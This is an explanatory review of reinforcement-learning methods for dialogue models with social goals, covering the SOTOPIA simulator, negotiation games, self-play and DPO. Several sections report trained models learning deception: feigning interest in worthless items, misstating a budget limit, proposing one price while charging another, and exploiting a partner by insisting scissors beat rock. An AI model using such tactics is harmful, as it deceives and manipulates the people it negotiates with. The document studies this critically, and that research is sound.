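# Training dialogue models with rewards to achieve social goals

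## Social goals in conversation and the SOTOPIA simulator

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means adjusting its parameters further so that it behaves in a particular way. Some researchers fine-tune models to achieve social goals, which are things a speaker privately wants from a conversation, such as agreeing on a price, persuading a friend, or settling a quarrel without ending the friendship. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a number for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that received high numbers. Here, the number depends on how far the model achieves its social goal. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) lists customer service, tutoring, conflict resolution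 and team coordination among the possible uses.

The best-known use of rewards in language models is to train them to give answers that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that each exchange normally consists of one prompt and one answer, and that the answer has no influence on the next prompt. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. A statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that checkers give a less noisy reward than human preferences do, but that correct answers may be rare and the check usually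 covers only a narrow notion of quality.

A conversation fits neither arrangement well. Each utterance changes what the other person says next, so a speaker partly creates the situation they must respond to. The quality of a single utterance is also only loosely related to the outcome of the conversation. Yu and colleagues give the example of a misleading claim that wins a better deal in a negotiation, whereas a correct result in mathematics usually requires correct steps. Other remarks have no visible effect on the goal at first but build the rapport that a later request depends on.

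Social conversations differ from checkable tasks in degree, since some end in something a test can examine. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective* (2026) uses dialogues in which participants coordinate a plan and submit final records, so a test can check whether the plan is feasible. But the records don't show whether the discussion supported them. Two conversations in the paper ended in the same feasible records, but only one contained a discussion that supported them.

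### One blanket, two friends

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2024) introduced the simulator that much of this research uses. In one example from the paper, two friends, William and Mia, are camping in the wilderness with one blanket when the temperature drops. William's goal is to keep the blanket for himself, Mia's is to persuade him to share it, and neither can see the other's goal. Mia asks whether she can have the blanket, and William answers that he is cold too and needs it more. She suggests sharing it so that both of them would be warmer, but he declines because he is uncomfortable staying that close to her. Mia then puts on more clothes and moves away from him, and the interaction ends. She has failed to achieve her goal, and the friendship seems to have suffered.

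Suppose a developer wants to train the model that plays Mia. This model is the policy, which takes in what Mia knows and has heard so far and gives a probability to each possible next utterance. An utterance is everything a speaker says or does in one turn, so moving away from William counts as one. The language model that plays William is the partner model. An episode is one complete conversation. After it ends, another language model, the judge, scores the conversation against a written rubric, and the developer can use that score as the reward.

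In self-play, copies of one model play both friends. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same model a different persona prompt for each participant, so every conversation yields training material from all sides. Progress in self-play is hard to measure when goals conflict. If the copy playing Mia becomes more persuasive while the copy playing William becomes harder to persuade, their scores may not change, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

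The blanket dispute is less stark than that, because the friends could take turns. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the same scenario and treat taking turns or sharing as the kind of solution a model should find. They average the two speakers' goal scores when selecting conversations for training. Under this average, a compromise can score highest, whereas if only William's goal counted, a flat refusal that keeps the blanket would score as well as a kind one and probably better than a compromise. The meaning of success in a conversation therefore depends on whose goals are counted and what else is counted with them.

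### How the simulator runs an episode

A task in SOTOPIA combines a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each. Both speakers know the scenario, which describes where they are and what is going on. In one example, a person is selling an antique chair on a patio for 100 dollars and another person is interested. The buyer's goal is to get it for 80 dollars and the seller's is to sell it for 90, so no price fully satisfies both.

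Zhou and colleagues wrote 90 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. For 60 of them, they gave GPT-4 vignettes from existing collections about everyday social life, social norms and bargaining. The other 30 came from templates filled with data on second-hand sales and on strangers looking for a mutual friend. The researchers checked all the generated scenarios by hand, corrected some and removed a tenth.

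The simulator then assigns characters from a set of 40, each with a name, age, gender, occupation, personality traits, moral and personal values, a decision-making style, a piece of public information and a secret. The relationship between two speakers determines how much of each other's profile they see. Family members, friends and romantic partners see everything except the secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information, and strangers see nothing. Neither speaker ever sees the other's goal.

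These details are included because they should affect which approach works. Zhou and colleagues describe someone who wants a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. An appeal to good manners may persuade a partner who values conformity, while a caring partner may respond better to hearing that the texting is hurtful.

The two speakers then take turns. At each turn, the model receives the scenario, its own character and goal, whatever it knows about the other character, and the conversation so far. It chooses one of five types of action: speaking, communicating without words (such as a smile or a hug), acting physically, doing nothing, or leaving. For the first three, it also writes what the character says or a description of what the character does. The episode ends when one speaker leaves or after 20 turns, a limit the researchers chose because people could usually finish most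 of the tasks within it.

The last step is scoring, which GPT-4 did in the original system using the same instructions as human raters. For each speaker and each of seven dimensions, it wrote out its reasoning and then gave a whole-number score.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the speaker achieved its social goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour is natural and consistent with the character |
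| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the speaker gained new and important information |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the speaker kept its secrets and private intentions |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the conversation helped or harmed the relationship, and the speaker's reputation |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the speaker broke social norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the speaker gained or lost, in the short and the long term |

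Secrets and social rules have no positive scores because the researchers regard discretion and decent behaviour as a baseline. Most training methods try to raise the goal score, in the first row, partly because GPT-4 agreed best with human raters on it. Papers often also report an overall score, the plain average of all seven scores. Given the ranges in the table, that average can only run from about −4.3 to 5.7, so 4 is a high score.

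The 90 scenarios, each with five pairs of characters, make 450 test tasks. Nearly every later paper uses a difficult subset called SOTOPIA-hard, though its definition has shifted. Zhou and colleagues originally applied the name to 20 tasks on which GPT-4's plausible worst score fell furthest below the plausible best score of any model. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses 14 hard scenarios out of the 90, and this has become the usual meaning. At five pairs each, these scenarios give 70 tasks, as both Hwang and colleagues and *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025) report. *SOTOPIA-Ω* describes them as tasks in which the two characters' goals typically conflict more severely.

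Goal scores on SOTOPIA-hard may not be comparable between papers because the test setups differ. Yu and colleagues run ten pairs of characters for each hard scenario instead of five. *SOTOPIA-π* tests its models against a fixed partner, GPT-3.5, while Hwang and colleagues use the same kind of model for both speakers and average the two results. A weak partner makes the other speaker do worse. In one episode, GPT-4 failed to find out whether it and its partner had a mutual friend because the partner kept ignoring the question. The judge also varies between papers.

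SOTOPIA has still become a common platform. *SocialVeil* (2026) lists several extensions, including one that links many episodes through memory to study behaviour over longer periods.

### The conversation as a decision process

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers need a mathematical description of the conversation, and they usually start with a Markov decision process. At each step, the decision-maker takes an action, and the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and that action. In a partially observable version, the decision-maker sees only an observation that reveals part of the state.

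Yu and colleagues write the process as $\langle S, A, O, T, Z, R \rangle$. From Mia's side, the states $S$ include everything relevant about the situation, among it William's goal, beliefs and emotions. $A$ contains the utterances she could produce and $O$ the observations she could have. The transition function $T$ describes how the state changes after she speaks and William replies, $Z$ determines what she perceives of it, and $R$ gives the reward, measured against her own goal. At turn $t$ the policy draws an utterance

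$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, g),$$

where $o_t$ is what Mia has observed, $g$ is her goal and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model. An episode is then the sequence $(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots)$ up to the end of the conversation. Zhou and colleagues use a version with several decision-makers, in which William has observations of his own and each speaker receives a list of seven rewards, one per dimension.

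The hidden part of the state includes William's goal, profile and secret, which SOTOPIA stores as text. The simulator stores no beliefs or emotions for him. If the partner model has anything like them, it is somewhere in the network's internal computation, and Mia's only evidence is what William says and does.

Most training methods leave out the hidden part of the state. Yu and colleagues treat the dialogue history and the speaker's own goal as the full state $s_t$, which turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the scenario and both characters' persona information, but also leaves out the partner's goal.

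This simplification need not make the policy's responses worse, because a complete history contains everything Mia has observed. A policy that reads all of it could in principle respond as well as one that first worked out William's state of mind. However, the formalism does not require the policy to infer his state of mind. Nor does it determine whether a model trained this way acquires theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge to others.

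The simplification also makes training average over different partners. Suppose William has just said he is cold too. Half of the partners who would say this will agree to take turns, which would give Mia a goal score of 8, and the other half will refuse everything, which would give her a 2. An offer to take turns then has an expected score of 5. This average is right only for the mix of partners in training, so it is too high if real people refuse more often than the simulated ones did. In self-play, the mix also keeps changing because the partner is learning at the same time.

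### The training methods in brief

Behaviour cloning is supervised training on conversations produced by a stronger model. In *SOTOPIA-π*, for example, two copies of GPT-4 play the characters, and a smaller model learns to reproduce their actions from the information each character had at the time. The smaller model learns only by imitation, so it gets no feedback on what its own utterances would have led to.

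A reward model is trained to predict the reward for an utterance. It is useful because reinforcement learning often needs a score as soon as the policy produces an utterance, while a judge of whole conversations can only give one after the conversation ends. Yu and colleagues train their reward model to estimate that score from only the state and the utterance.

The policy gradient is the basic rule for turning rewards into changes in the model:

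$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \, w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient term gives the direction to change the parameters so that utterance $a_t$ becomes more likely, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The weight $w_t$ measures how well the utterance turned out, and a negative weight makes the utterance less likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this update as ordinary language-model training with each response weighted by its reward.

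Using the raw reward as $w_t$ works badly because judges' goal scores are never negative, so nearly everything Mia says would become more likely. Algorithms therefore usually subtract a baseline, which is the reward expected from that situation. The difference is called the advantage. If Mia's score averages 5 from a given situation and 7 after she offers to take turns, the offer has an advantage of 2.

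PPO (proximal policy optimisation) obtains its baseline from a value network, a second model that learns to predict how well the conversation will go from a given state. PPO also limits each update. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set proportion in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further brings no additional benefit. *SocialRL* sets this proportion at 20 per cent.

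GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the same limit but drops the value network, which saves a good deal of memory. It samples several replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four replies to William earned 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages would be about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

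## Rewards computed from the result of a negotiation or game

When two people divide a set of items or agree on a price, a program can calculate each person's gain from the terms of the deal. A game like Werewolf, in which players argue about who among them is a hidden enemy, has a winner. Researchers can use the gain or the win as an outcome reward, a single reward for how the whole conversation ended, and they don't need a judge. But the policy learns only from the partners it meets in training, and those partners matter as much as the reward formula.

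### Dividing books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained small neural networks to bargain in English. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and chat about how to divide them. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points across the full set. When one player signals that they have a deal, both separately state the division. Each player scores the value of the items they receive, but both score zero if their statements differ or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

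The researchers paid crowd workers to play the game and collected 5,808 dialogues, about 80 per cent of which ended in a deal. A network trained to imitate these dialogues wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. One copy of it therefore practised against a second copy that stayed fixed. After each conversation, every word the learning copy had written received roughly the weight

$$\gamma^{T-t}(r-\mu),$$

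where $r$ is its final score, $\mu$ is the running average of its earlier scores, $T$ is the length of the dialogue and $t$ is the position of the word. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a word 20 places before the end got about 36 per cent of the last word's weight. Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because the language drifted away from human English when both copies learned. To limit the drift further, they made one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

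In one conversation from the paper, the model and a person negotiated over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the model and the other items were worth nothing. To the person, each book was worth 1 point, each hat 2 and the ball 2. The person rejected the model's first proposal, to take everything except the ball, but accepted its second, to take only the hats. The model scored 2 × 5 = 10 and the person, who got the books and the ball, scored 4 × 1 + 2 = 6. If the model's average score had been 6 until then, its last word would have received a weight of 10 − 6 = 4.

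The model's first demand included four books that were worth nothing to it, so giving them up later looked like a concession but lost it no points. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of this feigned interest, though they gave examples rather than a count, and wrote that the models had learned to deceive without any human design. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model feigns interest. An honest request for the hats at the start would also have scored 10 if the person had accepted it.

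Lewis and colleagues also used rollouts, which are simulated continuations of a conversation, to choose the model's next turn. The model drafted ten possible turns, simulated the rest of the dialogue five times for each, and chose the turn with the best expected score. This selection happens while the model is in use and doesn't change its parameters. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) uses rollouts during training instead, rewarding a buyer's reply according to how many simulated continuations end in a successful deal.

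The table gives the average scores out of 10 in *Deal or No Deal?*, counting a failed negotiation as zero. The human players believed they were talking to another person.

| Model | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
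| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Across all negotiations, reinforcement learning scored 1.7 points higher than imitation with the simulated partner but 0.4 points lower with people. Lewis and colleagues concluded that it outperformed imitation with people too, but this was true only of negotiations that ended in a deal (6.4 points versus 6.2). The models trained with reinforcement learning tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The simulated partner often gave in, whereas people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Some models also frustrated people by agreeing at the start of a message and then making a counter-offer.

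### Teaching a selfish negotiator to compromise

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the walkaways to the partner model used in training. Most of the human dialogues end in a deal, so a model that imitates them will accept almost anything. In one example, it accepts a deal that gives it 0 points and the other side 8. A policy trained against such a partner gains nothing by conceding. When two policies trained this way negotiated with each other, they averaged about 1 point each because neither conceded.

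The researchers tried two remedies on the same game. The first was to change the reward, using a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

$$U_i = x_i - a\max(0,\,x_j-x_i) - b\max(0,\,x_i-x_j).$$

Here $x_i$ is the policy's score and $x_j$ is its partner's. A selfish reward sets $a$ and $b$ to zero, so it equals the policy's own score. A fair reward sets both to 0.75, which penalises any gap between the two scores. The deal over the hats, with 10 points for the policy and 6 for its partner, would earn 10 under the selfish reward and 10 − 0.75 × 4 = 7 under the fair one.

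The other remedy was to change the partner. Chawla and colleagues first trained one selfish and one fair negotiator against the imitation model, then used these two as fixed partners to train four more. Any conversation that reached 20 utterances counted as a failure and gave both sides zero. About 100 people negotiated with each of the six models and then rated how much they liked it from 1 to 5.

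| Reward | Partner in training | Model's points | Person's points | Walkaways | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% | 3.87 |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% | 3.79 |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% | 3.87 |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% | 2.93 |
| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% | 3.01 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% | 3.50 |

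The selfish model trained against a selfish partner earned the most points for the two sides together. This is probably because its partner refused bad offers, so the model kept scoring zero when it held out and had to concede to earn points. The model trained against the fair partner didn't learn this because that partner gave in too easily, and it had the most walkaways of any model. The model with the highest joint score also seems to have found better trades, since its completed deals were worth 13.4 points to the pair, more than any other model's.

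Its lead was limited, though, because the six models' own points did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so the main benefit went to the people they negotiated with. The fair models also had fewer walkaways. Still, the three selfish models shared the same reward formula, and changing only the training partner roughly halved the failure rate.

### Large language models against a fixed opponent

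Recent work applies the same approach to large language models. In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to play three games through conversation with a fixed copy of the same model.

The simplest game is rock-paper-scissors with a conversation beforehand, which pays 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. In the second, two companies discuss prices and then each set one, over five rounds. The company with the lower price $p$ makes all the sales and earns

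$$(p-c)\,\frac{p_{\max}-p}{d},$$

where $c$ is the cost of a unit, $p_{\max}$ is the price at which nobody buys, and $d$ sets how quickly demand falls. The other company earns nothing, and equal prices split the profit. In the third game, a shop and a wholesaler agree on a number of units $n$ and a unit price $p$. The policy plays the shop, which earns $v(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n)-pn$ because each extra unit is harder to sell, with $v$ as the shop's retail price. The wholesaler earns $(p-c)n$, and both earn zero without a deal.

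To train on these results, the researchers split a conversation into several branches at one of the policy's turns. The policy wrote a different reply in each branch, the two models played every branch to the end, and each reply received its branch's reward. The researchers compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two replies more likely relative to the worse one.

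They also added a reward for leverage, meaning the highest expected payoff that any move could earn given the opponent's probability of playing each move. Against an opponent equally likely to play rock, paper or scissors, leverage is 1. If the conversation makes the opponent 80 per cent likely to play rock and 10 per cent likely to play each of the others, the best reply is paper, and leverage rises to 1.7. The researchers got these probabilities by prompting the opponent model, but could not get them from a person. Because the policy had become terse, a judge also gave a small reward for natural-sounding language.

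Training with GRPO raised the win rate in rock-paper-scissors from 31 to 73 per cent. DPO did best in the other two games. In the pricing game, the policy went from making a loss to earning 44 per cent of the largest possible profit, where perfect cooperation would give each side 50 per cent. Its score on a measure of bargaining power, where 0.5 is an even outcome, rose from 0.38 to 0.82.

In the sample conversations, some of these gains came from the opponent's poor play, so a high score against it is weak evidence of skill at persuasion. In the pricing game, the policy sold face cream that cost 70 dollars to make. In the last round it suggested that both companies charge 130, then charged 112 while its opponent charged 145. By the formula, this earned it 39,480 dollars, compared with 25,500 if both had charged 130. The opponent had lost every earlier round in the same way and never adjusted.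 In the bargaining game, a wholesaler whose boots cost 40 dollars a pair opened by offering them at 30 and ended up accepting 8.33 a pair for 15 pairs, a loss of about 475 dollars.

The policy didn't need to predict its opponent well either. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where it could not play paper, the policy won 42 per cent of games when trained with the game reward alone. Adding a reward for accurate predictions improved its predictions but cut its win rate to 21 per cent. With the leverage reward, it won 56 per cent of games, although its predictions were worse than before training.

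### Bargaining over a price

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, protected their opponent from the boot seller's mistake. They trained Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters, to buy products listed on Amazon. The seller was a fixed copy of the same model, and the software blocked any offer from it that fell below its cost. The buyer has a private budget $B$, the seller has a private cost $C$, and they have six rounds to agree on a price $P$. A deal gives the buyer

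$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}.$$

When the seller's cost is below the buyer's budget, the buyer's reward ranges from 0 for paying the whole budget to 1 for buying at cost. Ending without a deal gives 0, and an offer above the budget gives −1. Some products cost the seller more than the buyer can spend, so the buyer does best to walk away from them.

In one test, the buyer had a budget of 56 dollars for a cologne that was listed at 70 and cost the seller 23.24. Before training, the buyer offered 50, then 56, which it told the seller was its maximum, and its reward was 0. After training, it offered 10, then 25, then 30. It said it could go no higher than 30, although it had another 26 dollars to spend, and the seller accepted. Its reward was (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24), or about 0.79.

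Liu and colleagues describe four phases in the 60 rounds of training. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and by about the twelfth round sellers were often refusing to deal. It then raised its opening offers, and the rate of deals recovered. From about the thirtieth round it lowered them again but still closed around 90 per cent of the feasible deals, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion. The evidence for that explanation is weak. In the cologne conversation, the seller had revealed after the first offer that it couldn't go below 30 dollars, so the buyer mostly had to hold out for a price it already knew.

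The trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.77 on 128 products it had not seen in training, compared with 0.40 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other buyers tested. Its reward fell to 0.41 when the seller was GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training. That was still more than twice GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer against the same seller, although the trained buyer closed only 75 per cent of its negotiations and GPT-5.4 closed 91 per cent. The buyer's skill therefore carried over to a stronger seller, but the study included no human sellers.

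The reward for a failed negotiation also affects what a policy learns. Liu and colleagues' formula rewards walking away more than a bad deal. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains sellers to agree on contracts with seven to ten terms and makes the penalty for no deal worse than the worst possible contract. These sellers have a reason to accept any contract rather than leave. This may prevent the walkaways that Chawla and colleagues saw, but it would teach the wrong behavior to a seller with other customers.

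### When both sides learn

Training both sides at once raises a problem that training against a fixed opponent does not. In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied three such games in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, including one they designed to require conversation.

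In this game, Trust-and-Split, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each round they receive private hands of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, and then both ask for a number of coins at the same time. If the requests $p_a$ and $p_b$ add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to them:

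$$q_a = \frac{10\,p_a}{\max(10,\;p_a+p_b)}.$$

A player's reward is the number of coins received times their value. If both players ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets coins worth 100, an average of 50. The hands change, so both players gain in the long run by letting whoever has the winning hand take everything. But in a single round, the player with the losing hand earns 5 by asking for everything and 0 by asking for nothing.

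Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as part of a fixed environment. A greedy player earns more reward as long as its partner doesn't retaliate, so training makes both players greedier. Once both are greedy, the first to ask for less gets fewer coins. Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play with a version of GRPO, and all of them became greedy in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin.

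One fix is to reward each player with the sum of both players' points. Two models trained this way averaged 49.9 points per round with each other, almost the maximum. But against a greedy model, they earned 17.5 while it earned 50.6. Chawla and colleagues similarly found that selfish negotiators took advantage of fair ones.

Piche and colleagues instead adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes the weight in the policy gradient to

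$$w_t = A^1_t+\beta\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k.$$

$A^1$ is the policy's own advantage, $A^2$ is its partner's, $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term, and $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more weight. The added term trains the policy to reciprocate its partner's treatment. When recent rounds have gone better than expected for the policy, the sum is positive and actions that help the partner become more likely. When they have gone worse, the sum is negative and actions that hurt the partner become more likely.

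In Trust-and-Split, models trained this way averaged 41.6 when playing each other and lost narrowly to greedy models, scoring 26.2 to their opponents' 30.0. New policies trained to beat a fixed Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate with it, because exploiting it didn't increase their reward. Policies trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI running with little reasoning, learned to exploit it. One tactic was to insist that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins.

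The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play anyway, and all three runs with Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down. Training also requires the partner's rewards, which are available in a simulator but rarely in a real negotiation.

### Mixing calculated rewards with judgement

In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a system from Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, that phones hotel managers and asks them to lower their room prices. They worried that pushing too hard would damage the platform's relationships with hotels, so their training method, REPO, scores each reply in three ways.

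The main score comes from a reward model trained on 6,632 examples of better and worse replies, many of them labelled by the company's own negotiators. A judge then deducts points for misconduct, such as 5 for ignoring a manager's irritation, 20 for accepting a price above the limit and 30 for treating silence as consent. Finally, a program checks for faults such as broken formatting, mixed languages and repeated phrases. REPO adds the results of the judge and the program, limits the sum to between −100 and 100, and uses this value $E$ to adjust the reward model's score:

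$$R = R_{\text{model}}\left(1\pm\frac{E}{100}\right).$$

The sign is plus when the reward model's score is positive and minus when it is negative, so misconduct always lowers the total. With a 20-point deduction, a score of 2 becomes 1.6 and a score of −2 becomes −2.4. No deduction can push a positive score below zero, so a reply that breaks a serious rule may still earn a positive reward if the reward model scores it highly enough.

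Three experts rated the replies in 30 real conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. REPO averaged 4.63, compared with 4.30 for GRPO and 3.43 for the untrained model. On 45 conversations that an earlier system had handled badly, REPO fixed 76 per cent without introducing another problem, and GRPO fixed 44 per cent. These ratings measure the quality of the replies, not whether hotels cut their prices or stayed on good terms with the platform.

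### What the points leave out

A calculated reward accounts for trust only to the extent that losing it lowers the score. In Trust-and-Split, a player who takes too much may earn fewer points in later rounds, so a policy can learn to keep its partner's trust. A single negotiation has no later rounds. The cologne buyer can misstate its limit, and the face cream seller can propose one price and charge another, without losing any reward unless the other side reacts before the negotiation ends.

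Adding the other side's points to the reward doesn't fully solve this, because people care about more than their own results. In Chawla and colleagues' experiment, people earned the most, an average of 6.18 points, when they negotiated with the selfish model trained against a selfish partner. Yet they liked it less (a rating of 3.50) than any of the three fair models, which had earned them fewer points, and they were also less satisfied with the outcome. Each person negotiated only once, so the study can't show whether they would have avoided the selfish model the next time.

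In the dispute over the blanket, a program could check who had it at the end of the night. SOTOPIA has a judge assess whether William and Mia were still friends, because a program could not calculate that.

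## Training on the conversations a judge rates highest

Once a judge has scored a set of conversations, the simplest way to use the scores is to keep the best conversations and train the policy to imitate them. In the policy gradient, this gives every utterance in a kept conversation a weight of 1 and every other utterance a weight of 0. *SOTOPIA-π* applied this method in 2024 to Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

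### Generating and filtering the conversations

The researchers first had GPT-4 write the training tasks from short prompts in three collections about everyday social life. For each prompt, it wrote a scenario and two private goals. From "travel without food", for example, it produced two friends on a road trip who find that there is nowhere to eat for hours. One wants to press on, and the other wants to turn back or find the nearest town. Zhou and colleagues had checked the SOTOPIA test scenarios by hand, but nobody did this for the training tasks. None of the training tasks overlapped with the test. Each round of training used 100 tasks, with ten pairs of characters per task.

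Two models then played out each task. For behaviour cloning, both were copies of GPT-4. For self-reinforcement, both were copies of the model in training, so it learned from its own best conversations. The researchers also combined the two methods by training the model on GPT-4's best conversations first, then on the best of the new conversations it generated itself.

GPT-4 gave each character a goal score, and the researchers filtered the conversations by rank within each task. For self-reinforcement, they kept the top 20 per cent. For behaviour cloning, they kept the top two for each character, plus any lower-ranked conversation in which both characters scored above a minimum. That minimum was the lower of the task's average and the average for all tasks.

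An earlier method called ReST keeps everything above a fixed score and trains on better data over time. *SOTOPIA-π* first tried this, but the threshold needed careful tuning, brought little improvement and worked poorly across tasks of different difficulty. With a threshold of 7, for example, all ten conversations about an easy task might pass and none about the blanket, so the model would mostly practise what it could already do. Keeping the highest-rated share of each task's conversations guarantees examples from hard tasks too, although even the best two of ten may have failed at the task.

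### What the filtered conversations taught

The table shows goal scores after training. GPT-4 gave the scores, and GPT-3.5 was the partner model. The last column is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The researchers included this test because fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model lose knowledge.

| Model | All scenarios (180 episodes) | SOTOPIA-hard (28 episodes) | SOTOPIA-hard (140 episodes) | MMLU |
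|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.07 | 3.25 | 3.84 | 49.2% |
| Self-reinforcement | 5.83 | 3.96 | 4.12 | 43.5% |
| Behaviour cloning | 7.27 | 4.82 | 5.25 | 47.5% |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 7.62 | 5.71 | 5.34 | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 5.89 | 5.92 | – |

Over all scenarios, the combined method matched GPT-4. On SOTOPIA-hard, it scored 0.58 points below GPT-4 over 140 episodes, and human raters also placed the trained model well behind GPT-4. The paper describes the method as nearly matching GPT-4 on SOTOPIA-hard, but this is based on only 28 episodes, in which the method scored 5.71 and GPT-4 scored 5.89.

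Self-reinforcement also looks less valuable in the larger sample. After cloning, it added 0.89 points in the 28 hard episodes but only 0.09 in the 140 episodes. Yu and colleagues later repeated the procedure with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found a similarly small gain on SOTOPIA-hard, from 6.76 to 6.84. Nearly all the improvement on hard tasks therefore came from imitating GPT-4.

The same seems to be true of relationships. Although the researchers selected conversations only by goal score, the judge's relationship score over all scenarios rose from 0.56 to 2.10 after cloning. Self-reinforcement without cloning raised it to just 0.69. The cloned model probably picked up GPT-4's more considerate manner along with its ways of achieving goals.

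The combined method lowered the model's MMLU score by less than one percentage point, and the researchers concluded that it preserved the model's general knowledge. Self-reinforcement without cloning lowered the score by almost six points, a drop they did not explain.

### Learning from a better and a worse reply

A filter throws away the bad conversations, so the policy gets no direct signal about what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which did best in two of the three *GameTalk* games, learns from the worse reply in each pair as well as the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. That objective rewards good replies but penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage of training. Let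 $\rho(y)$ be the policy's probability of giving reply $y$ divided by the reference model's probability of giving it. For the best possible policy under this penalty, the ratio is

$$\rho^*(y)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is expensive to estimate because it is a sum over every possible reply. Solving the equation for the reward gives

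$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons. It sets the probability that a better reply $y_w$ beats a worse reply $y_l$ to $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both replies answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Training then minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

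$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big).$$

Suppose William has just said that he needs the blanket more. Mia offers to take turns in the better reply and repeats her demand in the worse one. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the offer and halves that of the demand, the expression in brackets becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63.

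DPO gives a pair more weight in the update when the policy ranks the two replies wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text. DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because it needs no separate reward model and no new replies during training. In their experiments it did at least as well as PPO, but the dialogue task consisted of single replies.

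### How much of a conversation to compare
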